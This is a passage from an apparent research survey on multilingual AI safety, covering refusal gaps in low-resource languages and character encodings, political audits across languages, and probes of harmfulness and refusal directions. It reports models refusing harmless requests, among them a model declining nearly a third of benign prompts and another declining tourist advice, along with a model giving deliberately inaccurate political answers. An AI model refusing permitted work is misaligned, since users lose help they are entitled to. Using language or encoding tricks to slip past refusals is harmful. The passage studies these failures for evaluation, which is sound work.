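*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave such replies a separate label. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified Somali translations of 100 harmful prompts, sent the originals and the translations to four open models, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each reply as refused, complied or unclear.

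| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

If every non-refusal counts as a success, attacks on Llama in Somali succeed 93% of the time, although Llama complied with only 12 of the 100 prompts. Aya refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also complied with fewer prompts, 4 in Somali and 17 in English. Across all four models, Dahir found that only 9 of the 30 Somali replies labelled as compliance were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

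Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma's replies were on topic for 62% of them, Aya's for 22%, Llama's for 6% and Qwen's for none. Much of the refusal gap in Somali therefore arises because some models can barely use the language. Aya declined 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets aren't matched, but these rates suggest that Aya wasn't selectively declining harmful requests.

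### Refusing harmless requests

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measured both rates in their 23 languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) measured both in English and 11 other languages for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models in Minionese. It used XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

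Llama refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Its refusals of unsafe prompts dropped significantly in 9 of the 11 languages, while its refusals of safe prompts didn't change significantly in any. Qwen's refusals of unsafe prompts stayed broadly stable, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Its harm gap, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones, was 81.5 − 6.4 = 75.1 points in English and 75.1 − 20.6 = 54.5 points in Turkish. The gap was smaller in Turkish mostly because Qwen refused more safe prompts.

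Models can also refuse harmful prompts more often in a lower-resource language. On 90 prompts that hide a harmful request in misleading framing, Llama's refusal rate rose from 28.9% in English to 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen's from 18.9% to 60.0%. The models may have recognised more of the harmful requests in Bengali, translation may have weakened the misleading framing, or the models may have refused more prompts of every kind. Al Sahili and colleagues don't report refusals of harmless prompts with the same framing, so the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

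Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) isn't always more common outside English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili, while Google's Gemini refused none in either language. The medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026) found the opposite for the older GPT-4o, which declined no harmless questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none.

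### Current models

Most of these results come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight more recent models in up to 60 languages. They turned 200 harmful prompts into templates, translated the templates and filled in the missing words in each language. They also filled the same templates with harmless words to make matched requests. Their measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answered in an unsafe way, which avoids counting garbled replies as successes. Five of the eight models show the range:

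| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

The gap has almost disappeared in Qwen3.5, remains large in Olmo and is reversed in Llama. GPT-OSS also gives few unsafe answers in any language, but it refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. The comparison with English isn't exact, because translating the prompts changes the choice of words as well as the language.

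Replacing generic details with local ones, such as an organisation from the relevant country, lowered the rate of unsafe answers in most models. When the researchers held the wording fixed, the generic and local versions produced unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the behaviours that produced an unsafe answer in either version did so in both. A benchmark that only translates English prompts will therefore miss some failures.

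Averages over 60 languages can also hide a language in which a model is less safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that could call an external tool, and looked separately at harmful requests that a model answered without calling it. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answers without the tool in any of seven languages. Gemma-4-31B gave them at rates from 1.7% to 24.5%, the highest in Igbo.

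*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on leading proprietary models. It covered ten African languages, using machine translations that native speakers reviewed and corrected. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each reply handled safety, for both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The proprietary models therefore still did worse in the African languages than in English, but by much less than Llama. The scores aren't refusal rates, and the judge may favour Luna's replies because the two models are from the same family.

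Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model, without a system prompt or the company's additional safeguards, gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. The tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but the card gives only the combined figures. If each language contributed equally, the harmless rate could be about 99% in six languages and 70% in the seventh. The tests also included no very low-resource languages, where the older models did worst.

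### Encoded requests and the harm gap

A model that refuses every message in an unusual alphabet gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful messages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, designed an experiment to expose this flaw. Of the eleven earlier papers they had read on disguised or translated harmful prompts, only one, by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models refused harmless prompts in the same disguise.

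They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless requests on the same themes. Each model received both kinds of request in three conditions, which gives six cells:

- plain text
- the scaffold, a template that announces an encoded message but contains the request in ordinary letters
- the full encoding, in which the same template contains the request in look-alike characters from another alphabet

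The loss due to the encoding is the harm gap in plain text minus the harm gap under the full encoding.

The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B. Their refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 0.38 to 0.95 in plain text, a spread of 0.57, and from 0.91 to 0.99 in look-alike characters, a spread of 0.08. The researchers simulated four identical models with 100 requests and found a typical spread of 0.04, so the spread in look-alike characters is only slightly larger than chance would typically produce. On harmless requests, the spread in refusal rates grew from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 in look-alike characters.

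A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first under the encoding, but it would miss that Llama refused harmless requests just as often. In plain text, Llama refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests, a harm gap of +0.82. Under the encoding, it refused 99% of both, so its harm gap fell to 0.00. Qwen refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, a harm gap of +0.61.

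The encoding raises Mistral's refusal rate from 38% to 91% on harmful requests and from 1% to 63% on harmless ones, so the model looks much safer only if the harmless requests are ignored. Its harm gap, the difference between the two rates, falls from +0.37 to +0.28. That fall isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence supports a fall in only three of the four models.

### Template or characters

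The encoded condition adds both a template and strange characters. The scaffold condition adds only the template, so that the two effects can be separated. Each cell gives the refusal rates for plain text, the scaffold and the full encoding, in that order. These rates come from a second run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
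|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93%, 99%, 98% | 10%, 83%, 99% | +0.83, +0.16, −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93%, 92%, 88% | 11%, 12%, 33% | +0.82, +0.80, +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96%, 98%, 93% | 16%, 46%, 50% | +0.80, +0.52, +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 37%, 60%, 91% | 1%, 12%, 64% | +0.36, +0.48, +0.27 |

Llama lost 0.67 of its harm gap when the template said the message was encoded, even though no characters had been changed. It refused 83% of harmless requests written in readable English. Most of Tülu's loss also came from the template, while nearly all of Qwen's came from changing the characters. In Mistral, the template appeared to widen the gap and changing the characters appeared to narrow it, but the template's effect isn't distinguishable from zero.

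Studies that compare only plain text with the full encoding attribute the effect of both changes to the characters, which would be mostly wrong for Llama.

### A second encoding

Zhang and colleagues then looked for other encodings that would give valid measurements. Of seven candidates, only the look-alike characters and Unicode's bold mathematical alphabet passed their checks on more than one model.

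The result from the first encoding didn't replicate in the second, a bold alphabet. Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests, a harm gap of +0.18 compared with 0.00 in the first encoding. Qwen's gap was +0.77, close to its level in plain text, and Tülu's was +0.38. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't read the bold alphabet, so its refusals don't show whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The complete loss of the harm gap is therefore specific to Llama with the first encoding. The results support only a narrower general finding, that the refusal rate on harmful requests alone doesn't show how much of the gap a model has kept.

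### Three stages of training

Differences between the four models could come from their data, training methods or base models. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training, all from the same base model. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example replies. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model when a program verifies that its answer is correct.

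| | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Gap lost to the encoding | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

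From the first stage to the last, the harm gap grew by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 under the encoding, so the difference between the two gaps barely changed. The increase under the encoding is clearly larger than chance (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38). A test with only harmful requests would have missed this increase, because refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

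Both gaps grew mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. An early version of the analysis had no plain-text baseline, and the researchers took the improvement on encoded requests as a sign that training was restoring the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the encoding. They withdrew that claim when the baseline showed the same decline in refusals of harmless requests. The result shows that a general improvement can carry over to encoded text, but not that training taught the model anything specific to encoded text.

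### Faults of measurement

The judge is the first source of error. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and told it to count a reply as a refusal if it merely repeated the request or was unrelated to it. When they gave it 1,500 items that contained only encoded text and no reply, it labelled every one a refusal. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without the replies that echoed the input, and rejected a result if the gap changed too much. Llama's gap under the look-alike characters changed by only 0.002.

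That check doesn't remove irrelevant replies. Two other models labelled in more detail a sample of the replies that the judge had counted as refusals, and they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of them as echoes or irrelevant replies. These figures are averages over several conditions, so they don't give the share for Llama, but some of its "refusals" of harmless requests may be replies of this kind.

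Minionese would probably count the same muddled reply as a successful attack, because it counts any reply that WildGuard doesn't label a refusal as a success. A confused model would look dangerous under this convention but safe under the other study's, so the two studies' refusal rates can't show whether languages or encodings weaken refusal more.

Judges built to detect successful attacks have the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues tried one that labelled 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks. They dropped it because it was detecting helpfulness.

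Some models used as judges also refuse to classify some replies. Claude Sonnet refused to classify 34 of the 800 replies in Dahir's study, so Dahir labelled those by hand. One of the models used to check Zhang and colleagues' judge declined 27 of 200 items, and declined harmful ones more than twice as often as harmless ones. If researchers drop such cases, they can lose a disproportionate share of the harmful replies, which matter most.

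A model can judge an encoded request only if it can read the encoding. None of the four models could read Base64, although the larger GPT-4 could in the earlier tests by Wei and colleagues. To measure comprehension, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to decode the request and restate it. They first required a near-exact match, which led them to wrongly count 328 attempts as failures. They also checked that the models could read harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model might refuse harmless requests more often just because it understood them less. Success rates for the two kinds of request differed by at most 0.02 in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding.

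Translation can introduce errors by changing whether a request is harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues had a separate model classify prompts before and after translation, and it classified 6.7% of the prompts it had labelled harmful in English as benign after translation. The model's labels also differed from the original ones for 11.3% of the English prompts, so the share that translation changed is uncertain. For the templates of Neuwinger and colleagues, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some of the over-refusals in that study, including those of GPT-OSS, may be reasonable refusals of requests that still sounded harmful.

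A model can also seem cautious because it writes a language poorly. Azime and colleagues often saw what they call incidental non-assistance, in which a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its reply is broken or incomplete. They warn that evaluations can overstate safety if they check for refusals but not for the quality of the language.

### What refusal rates leave open

Even perfectly measured refusal rates wouldn't show why the harm gap shrinks. In the threshold model, an input route can narrow the gap either by shifting all scores by the same amount or by bringing the scores of harmful and harmless requests closer together.

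Llama's response to the scaffold fits the first explanation. The template raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. If it did this by raising every score by the same amount, refusals of harmful requests would rise from 93% to nearly 100%, and they rose to 99%. The distinction between harmful and harmless could therefore be fully intact inside the model, even though the replies barely show it. But a model that had largely lost the distinction and refused everything in that template would produce similar numbers, because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%.

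Qwen's results fit the second explanation better. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 11% to 33%. If the encoding had raised all scores equally, refusals of harmful requests should have risen from 93% to about 99%, but they fell to 88%. For Qwen, the encoding brought the scores of harmful and harmless requests closer together. This calculation assumes a single score with a normal distribution and equal variance in both groups, which the replies cannot confirm.

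Comparisons between languages are ambiguous in the same way. The Swahili study attributes GPT-5.2's 169 English refusals to English surface patterns, but a model whose scores were all slightly lower in Swahili would behave the same way.

Zhang and colleagues used a probe to try to answer this question for encodings, but withdrew the result. They had trained the probe on plain versions of the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests, so it could succeed by recognising individual requests instead of harm. When they tested it on requests it hadn't seen, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its level in plain text. This suggests that the representation of harm is weaker in encoded text, but the test used only 100 requests of each kind, and they don't claim it as a finding.

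## Audits: how deployed assistants answer in different languages

Most people who use an assistant in Thai or Portuguese never send it a harmful request, but the language they use can also change its answers about health care, immigration or the news. Researchers study these differences by auditing the models behind current products, asking them realistic questions in different languages and comparing the replies.

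A difference between an assistant's answers in two languages could come from the training data, the translation of the question, a deliberate policy of the developer or a filter outside the model. Auditors usually can't inspect a commercial model to tell these causes apart, because its developer keeps the weights and training data private. Some audits include comparisons that provide evidence for or against one of these causes.

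### Where a neutral answer falls

Comparing political content requires a common scale, but a statement that sounds moderate in one language may sound partisan in another. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) built their scale from the model's own writing. For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The neutral point is where the neutral passages fall between the two sides.

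They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in 16 languages on 14 topics. This produced about 74,000 passages. Separate embedding models turned each passage into a vector, and a logistic-regression probe learned to tell the passages in favour from those against. This probe reads finished text, not the model's internal activations. If p is its estimate that a neutral passage x belongs with those in favour, the score is

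s(x) = 2p − 1

so a passage with p = 0.5 scores 0 and one with p = 0.7 scores 0.4. The researchers put the scores from three embedding models on a common scale and averaged them.

The measure is too rough for single passages. Three people rated passages in four languages without seeing the scores, and their ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.31 to 0.37. The two sets of English ratings correlated at 0.64. When averaged by topic, the ratings and scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.77. The scale is also odd for some topics. The positions for health care and public transport were "medical services" and "urban mobility", which few people oppose.

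### Language matters more than the choice of model

Amayuelas and colleagues then divided the variation in the neutral scores by source:

| Source | Share of all variation | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among the ten passages | 88.0% | – |

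Language accounts for about five times as much variation as the choice of model. Both effects are much smaller than the differences among the ten passages, each of which answered a differently worded prompt. These differences hardly shrank when the researchers removed randomness from the output of five of the models, so they come mainly from the wording.

The direction of the shift depends on the topic. The table gives averages over the 11 models, relative to each topic's average over all 16 languages. A positive figure means neutral passages lean towards the case in favour.

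| Topic | English | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | +0.71 | +0.05 | −0.96 | +0.13 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.43 | −0.32 | −0.18 | +0.24 |
| Health care | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.22 | +0.01 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.06 | +0.81 | +0.18 | −0.42 |

The widest gap, 1.67 points, is between the Arabic and Japanese answers on democracy. No language's answers lean the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct the differences with one adjustment per language.

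The 11 models shift in similar ways. Each model's pattern had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten, and the researchers estimate that this would be about 0.9 without sampling noise. The models come from nine developers, so one developer's policy can't explain the shared pattern.

Translation could contribute to the language effect, because Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts once and every model received the same versions. To estimate how much wording matters, the researchers compared neutral prompts that used different near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163 points, changing the language by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Wording could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, but a translation would have to matter more than a change of synonym to explain all of it.

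Another possibility is that models pick up the opinions of each language's speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries about their beliefs. They combined the countries' answers into one score per language, weighted by the number of native speakers. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 11 topics they could match showed a significant correlation. With only 16 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level even before that correction, so the survey neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

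The researchers also confirmed 790 refusals of these ordinary requests, about 1% of all replies. GPT-5.4 mini refused 5.45% of its requests, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The models refused 554 requests to argue against a position and 194 to argue for one. When the researchers excluded the combinations affected by refusals, language's share of the systematic variation rose from 62% to 69.5%, so refusals don't explain the language effect.

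### Questionnaires and model rankings

Many audits use a political questionnaire instead of free text. The most common is the Political Compass, which has 62 statements and scores the respondent from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. They sent every statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. These are the economic scores:

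| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models stay on the left, but their order changes. Four of the ten pairs of models swap places on the economic axis between English and Spanish. All four pairs include Mistral Large, which is the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. On the social axis, four pairs swap places in Spanish and five in French. Some of these reversals mean little because the models' scores were already close. The three GPT models, for example, are within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis in English.

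To check whether the official translations caused the shifts, the researchers repeated the test with new machine translations into Spanish and French. Of the 13 shifts that hadn't depended on a few statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Rewording the statements within each language made more difference, and eliminated GPT-3.5's economic shift of 2.13 points to the right in Spanish. A second questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but the pattern across models was different. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that a score describes how a model answers a particular questionnaire in a particular language, not a political position independent of both.

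Some studies find large differences between languages, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite one by Weeber, Ceron and Padó that found very few significant differences. It used statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight open Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings. Language often moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points but seldom changed the order of the positions.

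This doesn't conflict with the reversed rankings, because Debevc and colleagues compared the order of personas rather than models. They told each model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, and checked whether the personas stayed in the same order. In the larger models, the personas are too far apart for a shift of 0.8 points to swap them. The five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested span only 1.41 points on the economic axis in English, so a 0.8-point shift can easily swap two of them.

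The shifts are also compatible in size, at least for Spanish. In the five-model study, the average shift from English to Spanish was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. The average shifts to French were larger, at 1.81 and 2.02, partly because of GPT-3.5.

Debevc and colleagues also show that a score near the centre can reflect random answers rather than moderate ones. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gave answers with no detectable political direction. GPT-3.5 may likewise have moved towards the centre in French because its answers were less consistent, not more moderate. Its answers to two French translations of the questionnaire correlated at 0.83, compared with at least 0.93 for the other four models.

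The order of the answer options can also affect a model's score. A model that always picks the first option, "Strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the social axis and so looks authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by reversing the order of the options and their labels. Without such a step, a stronger preference for the first option in one language can look like a political shift.

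### Political questions in Chinese and English

Some governments require developers to restrict their models' output. China's 2023 rules prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and they require providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States. The questions were requests for plain information, for example about the reporter Gao Yu or the Great Firewall. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

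In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu report that all models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this can't be true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had refusal rates of 0% in Chinese. For every model they tested in both languages, the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups.

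Pan and Xu take this as evidence that training data can't be the whole explanation, since censored Chinese text should mainly affect answers in Chinese. The comparison doesn't fully separate policy from data, because a company that trains its model to follow Chinese rules may also do most of that training in Chinese. Their second comparison is stronger. On 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as the Charity Law, the gap between the two groups was much smaller, which a general tendency to refuse wouldn't explain. ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models from before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused least, but they note that its academic origins could be the reason. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

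Models can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A model can withhold information without refusing, by giving an inaccurate answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

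Models from American companies can answer political questions more favourably to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, without refusing in either language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate…*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, so counting refusals would not have revealed this difference.

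Waight and colleagues also tested whether training data was a cause, which most audits can't do. They trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. State media in the training data can therefore shift a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in GPT-4o or Claude comes from state media, because the researchers couldn't repeat it on those models.

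A model's answer can depend on the country a request is about as well as the language it is written in. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of the requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of those about five that don't. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Thailand's king but wrote all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

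The researchers sent these requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. DCN, a research network on digital constitutionalism, lists biased training data, inadequate checks by developers and interactions between safety measures as possible causes. A model might also treat a question in Thai as a sign that the user is in Thailand, so the language alone could trigger the same caution. To test that, researchers would have to vary the language and the country separately.

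### Official safety tests and outside filters

Developers and governments run safety tests on how assistants respond to harmful requests. Comparing languages requires separate results for each one, which Anthropic's combined figures for Claude Fable 5.1 don't provide.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, which aimed to build a better shared method for testing models in many languages. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Both people and a judge model scored the replies,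 because human scoring helps catch the errors that judge models make. Since the weights are public, other researchers can also look inside these models for the cause of any difference between languages.

When a commercial product refuses a request, the refusal may come from a safeguard rather than the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of the same model, but Anthropic gives Fable additional safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable declined a biology question in Korean but answered it in English, an auditor might not be able to tell from the replies whether the model or a safeguard caused the difference.

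Auditors can miss other filters because they usually reach models through an API, a programming interface that may bypass the controls in a consumer app. When Pan and Xu tried the products by hand, Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by telling the user to change the subject and then erasing the conversation.

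## Probes: does the model recognise harm when it does not refuse?

Refusal rates do not show whether a model recognised the harm in a request it answered. With an open model, researchers can look for signs of recognition by applying a direction or a probe to residual stream activations from requests that the model should have refused but answered.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

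Zhao and colleagues studied plainly worded harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. At each position, they checked whether the vector was closer to those for harmful requests that the model refused or to those for harmless requests that it answered.

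| Request | At the request's last token, closer to | At the prompt's last token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the last token of the request, the model's internal vectors group by whether the request is harmful. The researchers did not find this grouping at the neighbouring positions they checked. A few markers later, the vectors group by whether the model is about to refuse or answer. So when the model answers a harmful request, the internal pattern is consistent with recognising the harm but failing to refuse.

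Clusters can't show what a direction does, so the researchers also steered the models with the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse them, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish their effects.

They therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request now calls for a word of agreement. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give the results in both directions:

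| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changes the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is wrong but is a typical word of refusal. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The harmfulness direction can't simply favour particular words, because adding it to a harmless request produces "Certainly" in this test and a refusal when the request is given alone.

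Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction mostly carries a signal to produce refusal tokens, which fits the shallow-alignment account. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does.

The harmfulness signal also survived fine-tuning that trained models to accept harmful requests. A detector built from this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions and trains models to link them more closely.

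### A signal from the last token itself

Reading a request at its last token has a weakness: the vector there also depends on which token it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this with η², the share of the variation in scores that group membership explains:

η² = Σ n(g) (m(g) − m)² / Σ (s(x) − m)²

Each group g contains the n(g) requests that end in the same token. The group's average score is m(g), the overall average is m, and s(x) is the score of request x. Suppose two requests that end in a full stop both score 1, and two that end in a letter both score 5. The overall average is 3 and both sums equal 16, so η² is 1, which means the last token explains all the variation in scores, whatever the requests ask for.

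In 71 of the 75 training runs in that study, the last token explained the scores along the harmfulness direction, so the study didn't use that direction for comparison with refusal. But when it removed the average effect of each last token, the scores from models trained in the same way still correlated at 0.74. The scores therefore carried other information too.

Zhao and colleagues' clusters could have the same problem. If their harmful requests tended to end with different punctuation from their harmless ones, an answered harmful request might fall near the refused ones because of its punctuation. Punctuation doesn't explain the results with the added question as easily, since a direction that represented only punctuation shouldn't change whether the model judges baking a cake to be harmful.

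### A direction from high-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues asked whether harmfulness is still readable in languages where refusal fails. They extended PolyRefuse, a set of machine-translated requests, to 23 languages and tested each with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Six of the languages were low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
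|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

Some languages are extreme cases that don't show up in the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it refused more often but was still almost unable to tell the two apart.

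The researchers pooled activations from the ten high-resource languages and computed one difference-of-means direction from them. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests in those languages. They then used the same direction to score requests in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

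Some loss of information about harm can occur even with such an AUC. In the threshold model, means that were 3 apart gave an AUC of 0.98, while an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to means only about 1.5 apart. With a cut-off halfway between these closer means, the model would refuse 77% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones. Moving the cut-off couldn't restore the original refusal rates, because the means would be only about half as far apart as in the original example.

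### Lower scores and a larger dose

The downward shift in the scores of harmful requests appeared in all three models. To test whether this shift affects refusal, Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations at 13 strengths, starting from zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose in low-resource languages but peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource ones, as expected if the scores start lower. This difference in strength is more informative than the rise in refusals, because adding the direction strongly enough can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

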